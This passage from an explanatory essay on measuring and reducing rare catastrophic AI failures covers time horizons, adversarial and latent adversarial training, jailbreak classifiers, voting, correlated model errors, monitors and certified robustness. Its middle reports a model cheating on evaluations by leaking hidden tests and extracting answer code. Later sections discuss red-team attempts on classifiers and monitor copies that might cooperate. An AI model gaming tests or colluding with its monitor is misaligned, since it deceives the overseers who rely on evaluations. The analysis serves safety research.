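That number is too uncertain to rely on. In March, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both changes in full to GPT-5 gives a k of about 2.4 and a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes, 27 times the original estimate. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and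 a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have. On the curve, doubling H at a fixed task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2⁻ᵏ. With H doubling every four months, ordinary progress would cut the failure rate tenfold about every 16 months if k is 0.8, or about every six months if k is 2.4. That would be very good news if it continued through the rare failures.

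There are several reasons to doubt that it would. METR's estimates become less certain as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. She notes that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of those are guesses. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so one model's horizon varies widely between kinds of work.

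METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

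Progress on real work also seems to lag behind the benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If growth is slower, each additional nine of reliability would take longer to reach.

### How an average improves while rare failures stay

Suppose a model makes ordinary mistakes on 10% of requests. One request in 100,000 contains an unusual combination of circumstances, and the model responds to half of these requests with a catastrophic action. The developer then trains a new model that makes ordinary mistakes on only 2% of requests but handles the unusual combination no better.

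| Per million requests | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Catastrophic actions | 5 | 5 |

The average failure rate has fallen fivefold and the catastrophe rate hasn't changed.

Ordinary training tends to produce this result because it minimises average loss. A kind of request that makes up one in 100,000 training examples has about that share of the influence on training, unless the model does extremely badly on it. Improvement on rare requests then has to come from what the model learns on common ones. This often happens, which is why better models generally handle strange requests better, but it isn't guaranteed for any particular kind of request.

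The better model may even cause more harm. If customers trust it and use it three times as much, catastrophes triple.

Some failures also become more common as models get better. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. A less able model might not have found either trick. (METR adds that the wording of its prompts can also affect how often models cheat.)

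### Training on failures

Adversarial training tries to deal with rare failures by making them common in training. An attacker, which may be a person or a program, looks for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer trains on them. For images, with θ for the network's parameters and δ for an allowed change to image x, the goal is

minimise over θ: the average over x of [the largest loss over δ on x + δ]

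Adversarial training still minimizes the average loss over images, but it measures each image's loss on the worst-case alteration of that image instead of the original. Models trained this way do much better on RobustBench, but even the leading model fails on nearly three in ten images under attack, and the training often reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

In 2022, Redwood Research tried to get much further on a task it could control. The task was to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one sentence in which nobody got hurt. Ziegler and colleagues used one language model to write the continuations and trained a small classifier to reject those that described an injury, treating a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

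They began with about 166,000 labelled excerpts from fan fiction, then attacked the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that it missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased those descriptions. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

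The researchers also set the classifier to reject any continuation it rated more than about 0.2% likely to describe an injury. This cautious threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers liked those that passed about as much as unfiltered ones.

Of 100,033 fresh excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and the classifiers with adversarial training missed two or three. A failure rate of two in 100,000 is impressive for 2022, but it came from the cautious setting, and adversarial training made no measurable difference. The sample was too small to show one. To tell whether training had halved such a low rate, the team would have needed people to label more than two million excerpts for each classifier.

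The training helped somewhat against attackers. Contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. That slows attackers but doesn't stop them, and other people can reuse a failure once somebody has found it.

The team later said that it had fallen well short of its goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and that it regretted the upbeat tone of its first announcement. One researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage with a blatant injury that the final classifier scored at 0.10%, below the cautious limit. The team thought that its classifiers had been too small to learn from the attacks, that contractors had mostly written borderline cases, and that the classifier may have learned to recognise the attackers' style instead of injuries.

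The team also declined to call the project proof that adversarial training fails, because its own choices could explain the result. That seems fair, since a classifier that doesn't understand a sentence will miss the injury in it, and current models understand far more. The catastrophes that worry the team most are different because only a sufficiently skilled model could carry them out.

### Attacks inside the network

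A human attacker has to find an actual sentence that makes the model fail. Latent adversarial training skips this step by altering the network's internal activations. Write the network as two parts, with f for the early layers and g for the later ones. The developer solves

minimise over θ: the average over x of [the largest loss over δ on g(f(x) + δ)]

where δ is now a limited change to the numbers passed between the two parts. In a targeted version, the attack pushes the activations towards a harmful answer, and training teaches the later layers to refuse anyway. The hope is that one internal change covers many prompts that nobody has thought of, including the hidden trigger phrases known as backdoors.

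In 2024, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested a training method that made language models harder to jailbreak than an earlier form of adversarial training did, with far less computation. It also helped remove backdoors whose triggers the trainers did not know. The tests measured attack success rates on lists of harmful requests. Even if no attack succeeded on a list of 500 requests, that would only show a failure rate below about 6 in 1,000, and only for the attacks tested.

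Some of the internal changes may also correspond to no possible prompt, so training the model to resist them is wasted effort. A real prompt may push the activations further than the limit on δ allows, so training would not cover it.

### Classifiers trained on generated attacks

Redwood's design, a strict classifier in front of a capable model, is now common in commercial products. The main change is that language models now generate the attacks. For its Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, Anthropic listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a model produce examples of each in many styles and languages, and trained classifiers to check users' prompts and the model's answers.

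The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by about 0.4 percentage points. The generated attempts probably resemble the attacks used in training, so people tested the system too.

In early 2026, Anthropic described a successor that needed less compute and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Attackers made roughly 200,000 attempts to break it in about 1,700 hours of work and found one serious weakness. That is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ serious weaknesses per attempt, the lowest figure reported for any of these training methods.

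Finding one serious weakness took about 1,700 hours of skilled work. That figure is better read as a measure of the effort an attacker needs. It can't serve as a failure rate in the engineering sense, because an attacker's attempts depend on one another and the weakness might work every time somebody uses it. A determined group could put in that many hours.

### Training against an estimated probability

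All these methods train on failures that an attacker has found. Wu and Hilton, whose estimators for tiny probabilities came up earlier, propose going further. If a program can estimate the probability p̂ of a catastrophic output, a developer can include that estimate in the training goal:

loss = ordinary loss + c × p̂

where c sets how much the developer cares about catastrophe compared with everyday performance. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is close to adversarial training, because the sampler has to find failing inputs first. The more ambitious version uses an estimator that works from the network's activations and can return a positive probability when no failing input is known. Training could then reduce a risk that no attacker has managed to trigger.

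The estimator has to meet a higher standard in training than in testing. Training adjusts the network to lower p̂, and it can do so either by lowering the true probability or by making the estimate less accurate.

In the earlier example with three outputs, suppose training removes the harmful answers A and B, but the model starts giving a third harmful answer, C, as often as it gave A and B combined. If the proposal never produces C, the estimate falls to zero even though the model gives harmful answers as often as before.

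Random errors can make a model look safer than it is, even when the estimator has no blind spot. Suppose its estimates fall within a factor of 16 of the truth 95% of the time, and a developer compares 1,000 equally dangerous versions of a model. The version with the lowest estimate will look about 100 times safer than it is. Training effectively compares many more versions.

Estimating again with fresh samples would expose this second problem, because chance errors don't repeat, but the same estimator would still miss C. Developers could rebuild the proposal after each round of training and check the results with a different kind of estimator that they never use in training. This check loses value each time someone uses it to choose between models. So far, researchers have tested estimators only on models that weren't trained to produce misleading estimates.

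### Repairing faults one at a time

Whether training on found failures lowers the total failure rate also depends on how many separate causes those failures have. Adams's study of IBM software, which had many "5,000-year" faults, is a discouraging example. Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from repairing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which turned up early. After that, a typical user did better to wait for a failure than to install every repair in advance, partly because repairs introduce new faults.

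An AI system could be in the same position. Suppose its catastrophic failures have 10,000 unrelated triggers, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per action. The total probability of failure is 10⁻⁶ per action, or 1,000 failures in a year of 10⁹ actions. A team that perfectly repairs every trigger it sees will remove about 950 of the 10,000 triggers in the first year, reducing the failure rate by less than 10%.

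If the failures share a few causes, the same effort removes many more of them. On one of the maths templates that Kim and colleagues used, most of a model's failures involved a single fraction, so one repair could fix most of them. Ziegler and colleagues also found some overlap, since training on earlier attacks made later ones harder. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so the remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that three rounds of training had missed.

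A patch to a program like IBM's usually repairs one fault, while a training example can improve a neural network's behaviour on many similar inputs, including some that nobody has tested. The change can also worsen behaviour that was fine before, and how far it will spread is hard to predict.

A developer can get a rough idea of which case applies by sorting observed failures into kinds. In a random sample from real use, the share of failures whose kind appeared only once is a good estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, of how much of the failure rate comes from kinds that haven't appeared yet. If every repair works and does no damage, repairing every kind seen so far could remove about 95% of the failure rate when 5 failures in 100 are one of a kind, but only about 40% when 60 are.

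## Voting, backups and monitors

Developers who can't make a model reliable enough on its own can still build a system that tolerates some of its failures. Engineers do this through redundancy, installing several parts to do one job so that the system fails only if several of them fail together. Redundancy works very well for parts that wear out. For software, including AI models, the gain is usually much smaller than it would be if failures were independent, because programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

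### Two out of three

Suppose three units work out the same answer and a voter passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. Each unit fails on a given input with probability p, independently of the others, and the voter never fails. The system then fails in two cases:

- Exactly two units fail. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3p²(1 − p).
- All three fail, with probability p³.

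Adding these gives

system failure probability = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 10⁻³, the system's failure probability is about three in a million, so three units with voting are over 300 times as reliable as one. Voting helps only if each unit is right more than half the time. If p is 0.6, voting raises the failure probability to 0.65.

A safety shutdown system needs a different arrangement, in which either of two channels can shut the plant down. The system then misses an emergency only if both channels fail, which has probability p² if each fails independently with probability p. But a false alarm in either channel also shuts the plant down.

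### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure strikes several units at once for the same reason, such as a shared power supply or a mistake in the specification that all of them follow. Engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures hit every unit together and that the rest are independent. For two-out-of-three voting,

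system failure probability ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 10%, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The total is about 10⁻⁴, over 30 times the figure for independent units. The difference grows as the units get better:

| Failure probability of one unit | Voting, independent failures | Voting, 10% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
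| 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If all the units share a tenth of their failures, voting can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of ten, however many units vote. With five units that each fail on one input in 10³, a majority would fail on about one input in 10⁸ if the failures were independent, but on one in 10⁴ if 10% of them were shared.

Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, they put the chance anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

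### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Copies of one program all contain the same bugs, so engineers have tried N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the programs vote. Its supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

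Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

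Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs eight programs failed together, and Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published some five years later, gives average failure rates of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs voting. Voting therefore cut the failure rate about 17-fold, but would have cut it more than 400-fold if the programs had failed independently at the same average rate. In the beta-factor model, this means roughly 6% of the failures were shared.

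The critics were mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students. They argued that the student programs were developed casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own later experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they grant that one of those experiments may have used deliberately hard test cases. As far as they could find, the later UCLA experiment counted faults but did not test whether failures coincided. A count of faults can miss coinciding failures because some inputs are harder to handle correctly, and two programs can fail on the same input through different faults, as many of Knight and Leveson's did.

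A later study, led by NASA and including one of the critics, also found that voting helped less than it would if failures were independent. With 20 programs from four universities, voting cut the average failure rate 30-fold, from 0.006 to 0.0002, where independent failures would have given at least a 50-fold cut. The shortfall was much smaller than in the first experiment, so the effect of shared failures clearly varies with the task and the programmers. Nobody in the dispute produced a controlled comparison showing that a better process removes this effect.

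The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority of programs went wrong, while one critic counted only inputs on which the wrong answers were similar, since a voter can detect disagreement. Which definition is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if they differ, so a disagreement only delays trains. An aircraft can't stop in flight, although the Airbus A310 could disconnect its flap controls when programs disagreed and fly on with backup procedures.

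### Why independence can't be shown at very low rates

Butler and Finelli explain why, for very demanding targets, engineers cannot check each new system for independence and then use the simple formula. A two-out-of-three system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so its failure rate is at least as high as the rate for any pair. To show that the system meets a target of 10⁻⁹, testers would have to show that each pair meets it too, which would take as much testing as the system itself.

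In their example, each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, so independence implies joint failures about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If joint failures really occurred once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing none. Engineers who assumed independence would then estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, several hundred times too low. Experiments can therefore disprove independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't confirm it at these failure rates.

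In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) discuss a shutdown system with two channels. They expect the channels to fail together more often than they would by chance, because some demands are harder than others for every programmer, and they know of no simple way to put an upper limit on how often this happens. An assessor therefore has to evaluate the two channels as a whole.

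They then ask whether it helps to record each channel's failures as well as the pair's. In one calculation, the assessor already knows that channel A fails on one demand in 1,000 and channel B on one in 2,000. If the channels failed independently, the pair would fail with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷. The assessor instead treats every degree of overlap between their failures as equally plausible. After 10,000 tests with ten failures of A, five of B and no joint failures, the assessor can be 95% sure only that the pair's failure probability is below 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is 360 times the figure for independent channels. Without the single-channel records the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, so they help, but not much.

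Littlewood and colleagues take the absence of joint failures as a sign that the channels tend to fail on different demands. That inference seems too strong, since independent channels would also be expected to produce almost no joint failures, only 0.005 in 10,000 tests.

The method can also give misleading results. If neither channel fails in the 10,000 tests, the assessor's median estimate of the pair's failure rate rises from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. When each channel's failure rate is held fixed, more joint failures mean fewer demands on which either channel fails, so a run without failures makes joint failure look more likely. Littlewood and colleagues call this result clearly wrong and attribute it to the assumption that the assessor knows the channels' failure rates exactly.

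### Language models that make the same mistake

Developers can get several "versions" of an AI system cheaply by asking models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set (random guessing would give 33%) and 42% of the time on the second (random guessing would give 13%). Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. This is evidence against the hope that better models will make better backups for one another.

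The failure rate of a vote also depends on how often models are wrong at the same time, which those percentages don't measure. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. On one of those questions, they all picked the same wrong option. If each model had independently missed 60% of the questions, the chance of all 37 missing a given question would have been about six in a billion. Some of the 160 may have faulty answer keys, but no vote among these models could have produced the listed answer to any of them.

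Random guessing is also a weak comparison, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by estimating the chance level for each question from the mistakes of the other models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair on how often both gave the same wrong answer, with 0 for the chance level and 1 for the maximum. The average score was about 0.14, so a good deal of the overlap remains after the correction.

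Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models overlap least. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the texts of two models together. If the joint file is much smaller than the two separate files combined, the texts share patterns. After removing the similarity that comes from using the same characters equally often, they found that the pairs with the fewest shared patterns scored 0.086 and the pairs with the most scored 0.167. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference.

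A developer could use this to choose a backup model without access to either model's internals. The relationship is fairly weak, though, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a vote among dissimilar models does better.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can still work extremely well for the right task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move makes it fail.

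Their system divides the work as finely as possible. Each call to the model covers a single move, and the prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is wrong with probability q, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the chance that the wrong one wins is

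qᵏ/[qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ]

For small q this is about qᵏ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what they saw for answers of normal length, the arithmetic over the whole puzzle is:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move per step | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10⁻³ | Practically zero |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 35% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% |

The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a required lead of three votes, and solved the puzzle without a mistake. By the rule of three, a perfect run of this length gives 95% confidence that the error rate per step after voting is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the formula, which assumes independent errors.

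Several features of the puzzle made this possible. Every step has one correct answer, so the system can count votes by checking for exact matches. The researchers also knew the correct move at each step, which let them measure the error rate beforehand and choose k, though the vote itself doesn't use the correct answers. The mistakes were mostly random, so a second attempt was usually correct. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong twice. This is weak evidence, because at an error rate of one in 1,000 each run would have contained only about ten errors. Seeing none of ten errors recur is compatible with a quarter of them being repeatable.

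The full run contained some repeatable errors. One step needed 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers for that step, and in both the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and illegally moved it. The two answers recorded the new position differently, so they counted as separate candidates and split the wrong votes.

Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, which they took as signs of a confused model. The error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding both kinds of answer hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

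If the model had made the same mistake 60% of the time on some step, requiring a three-vote lead would have picked the wrong move 77% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would have picked it more often. The majority votes on school maths questions described earlier had the same limit: they removed one-off errors but left the ones tied to particular numbers.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the execution of a known plan. They say it is still unclear which important problems can be broken into such small steps, and that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail. A coding agent deciding whether a file is safe to delete has no list of correct moves to follow, and several copies of it may well misread the same file.

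### A model and its monitor

A monitor is a second system that checks a model's actions and blocks or reports the dangerous ones. Harm gets through when the model fails and the monitor misses the failure, so the basic formula is

rate of uncaught failures = (model's failure rate) × (share of those failures that the monitor misses)

This holds without assuming independence, but the second factor has to come from the failures the model actually produces, as in the century example.

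Suppose a model meets two kinds of situation. Testers measure the monitor by staging failures in both kinds, in the same proportions as in ordinary use.

| Situation | Share of actions | Model's failure rate | Share of failures the monitor misses | Uncaught failures per billion actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% | About 100 |
| Unusual | 1% | 10⁻² | 30% | 30,000 |

The model's average failure rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the monitor's average miss rate is about 0.4%. Multiplying them predicts 800 uncaught failures per billion actions, but the true number is 38 times higher. Half of the model's failures happen in unusual situations, where the monitor is also at its worst, so the monitor misses 15% of real failures rather than 0.4%. Littlewood and colleagues describe the same problem in shutdown channels, where whatever makes a case hard for one channel tends to make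 it hard for the other.

Halving the monitor's misses in routine situations would prevent about 50 uncaught failures per billion actions. Having a person approve every action in the unusual 1% of situations would prevent nearly all 30,000, if the person were reliable and the system could recognise those situations.

Testers therefore need to measure the monitor's catch rate on failures that the monitored model makes on its own, in the situations where they arise, and to count separately the failures that could cause a catastrophe. Such failures are hard to collect. In the earlier example of one catastrophe per century, the model failed on one dangerous opportunity in 10,000, so 30,000 staged opportunities would yield about three failures, far too few to test a monitor. Testers can instruct a model to misbehave and check whether the monitor catches it, but a model following instructions may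 misbehave more obviously than one that has misunderstood its task. Rare-event sampling could supply more of the model's own failures, along with the weights needed to restore their true proportions, if the sampler can find them.

A monitor's usefulness also depends on its timing and its false alarm rate. If it reports a database deletion only after the fact, the data can be recovered only if someone kept a backup. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions, a service with 10⁹ actions a year will produce about a million false alarms, and reviewers will have to find a handful of real ones among them. Checking only the 100,000 dangerous opportunities a year in the earlier example would cut the false alarms to about 100.

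The choice of monitor affects how many failures it shares with the model it watches. A second copy of the same model is convenient but risky, and copies may even cooperate, as the agents did in the Hugging Face attack. A model from another company is probably better, though results from Kim, Garg and colleagues call for caution. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Likewise, a monitor that misreads a situation the same way as the model it watches will approve the action.

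A second monitor is worth adding only if it catches failures the first one misses, so testers should measure it on those. A fixed rule that blocks any payment above a set amount might catch fewer failures overall than another language model would. It could still be the better addition, because it works even when both models are wrong about what the payment is for.

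## Mathematical certificates and proofs

A rule that blocks every payment above a set amount is simple enough for an engineer to prove that it works. The proof covers all payments, including ones no tester would think of, and it takes the same effort whether dangerous payments are one in ten or one in a billion. But by the rule of three, showing a tenfold lower failure rate through testing takes ten times as many tests, all without a failure.

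A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a system's behaviour that holds under stated assumptions. Within its scope, it removes the need to sample inputs, know the operational profile or guess what an attacker will try. It still requires a specification, which is a precise statement, made in advance, of what counts as a failure. A certificate gives no protection against harm that the specification leaves out.

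### Randomised smoothing

A cleverer attack could lower the robust accuracy that Croce and colleagues report for a model. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
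2. Have the network classify every copy, and take the class with the most votes as the answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.
4. If p is above one half, the certified radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p) is 1.16. No change to the picture smaller than R can alter the winning class. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could alter one colour value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 colour values by about 8 steps each.

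The proof considers the worst network that could have produced the votes. An attacker's change of size d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share p of the votes, Cohen and colleagues find the one that loses the most votes from such a move. Its boundary between classes is a straight line at right angles to the move, and its winning share falls to

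Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

The worst-case network's vote share stays above one half as long as d is smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The real network can't lose more votes than the worst-case network, so the proof doesn't depend on the real network's internals and applies to networks of any size.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was too large. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Reducing the chance of error from 0.1% to one in a billion takes only about three times as many copies for the same bound on p.

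A more serious limitation is that the certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may be wrong. A network that consistently mistakes a lorry for a road sign can have a large certified radius for that wrong answer. A working system also has to estimate the vote from a limited number of copies, and it abstains when the result is too close to call. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures. An attacker can force abstentions, so the system needs a safe fallback for when it abstains.

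### Certified accuracy is another average

Researchers usually publish certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some value. Two recent methods have raised it considerably. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the amount of noise separately for each picture, because small radii need little noise and large radii need a lot. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, clean up each noisy copy with an image-generating model and train the classifier on the cases where the cleaning goes most wrong. Their ImageNet results are below, with each smoothed model's accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets:

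| Method | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% (74.0%) | 48.0% (74.0%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) |

The last row comes from only 100 pictures, so the 74% is compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 82%. The guarantee also lowers accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from an ordinary classifier that gets 88.6% of ImageNet pictures right without smoothing.

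On CIFAR-10, the certified figures are well below the uncertified ones. At radius 0.5, the best method in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison certifies 63.4% of pictures. Wang, Pang and colleagues reported in 2023 that attack programs failed to break their model on about 85% of pictures at nearly the same radius. Some of the pictures in the gap are probably safe but hard to certify, and a better attack might break others, but nobody knows how many of each there are.

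Other certificates use no sampling. If a network's output can change by at most K for each unit of change in its input, and the score for the winning class is m above the point where the answer would flip, then no change smaller than m/K, the certified radius, can flip it. Finding a small K is difficult. The simplest bound multiplies the limits of all the layers, so 20 layers that each at most double a change give a K of about a million and a radius too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds the network from operations that never enlarge a change, which keeps K at 1. Its networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million, and they improved on earlier certified accuracy of this kind on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1.

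*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying 81% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 3, measured as the sum of all changes, compared with 29% for the strongest earlier method it compares against. The method replaces the network near each picture with a linear approximation, and the votes with a fitted distribution. A guarantee about the approximation applies to the real network only if someone also bounds the approximation's error.

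A certified accuracy of 74% leaves 26 test pictures in 100 with no guarantee of a correct answer, and it applies to new pictures only as well as the test set represents them. A system could try to certify each new picture as it arrives and send any that fail to a person, but a certificate would then guarantee only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. The radii are also tiny compared with the changes that real conditions produce. Brightening every colour value of an ordinary ImageNet picture by one step out of 255 is a change of size 1.5, and fog produces a change far larger than any radius in the table.

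### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

Researchers settle for proving that an image classifier's answer doesn't change because nobody can define mathematically what a lorry looks like. A network whose inputs are physical quantities allows a more useful specification. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision table took up about two gigabytes, so its developers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds. Each network scores five pieces of advice, which are weak or strong turns to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

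In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. That means a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the other aircraft. Infinitely many inputs fit that description, so testing can't cover them all.

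The proof is possible because each hidden unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once the program fixes which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input in the range leads to the forbidden advice. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Reluplex rules out most of them in bulk and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to. It proved the head-on property for all 42 networks on which the team checked it. For another property, it found inputs on which networks gave forbidden results, which gives engineers exact cases to fix.

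Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 units, and only if they were trained in a way that limited their abilities. Today's best tools solve most ACAS Xu problems in seconds and can verify image networks with millions of parameters, but usually only for very small changes to one picture at a time. Large language models have many thousands of times more parameters, and no one can describe "harmful text" as a region with a few inequalities.

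*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies, lists "specifiability" and "verifiability" among seven main challenges. It points out that data, rather than a programmer's instructions, determine what a trained component does. A programmer's instructions usually follow from a written requirement, but a set of examples does not.

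Even a correct proof concerns a mathematical model of the network. Real computers round their numbers, and Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit the rounding to find inputs that violate a property a verifier has reported as proved. The ACAS Xu property is also limited to one piece of advice at a time. Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on the accuracy of the sensors, how quickly the drone turns and what the other pilot does.

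### Certificates over a set of prompts

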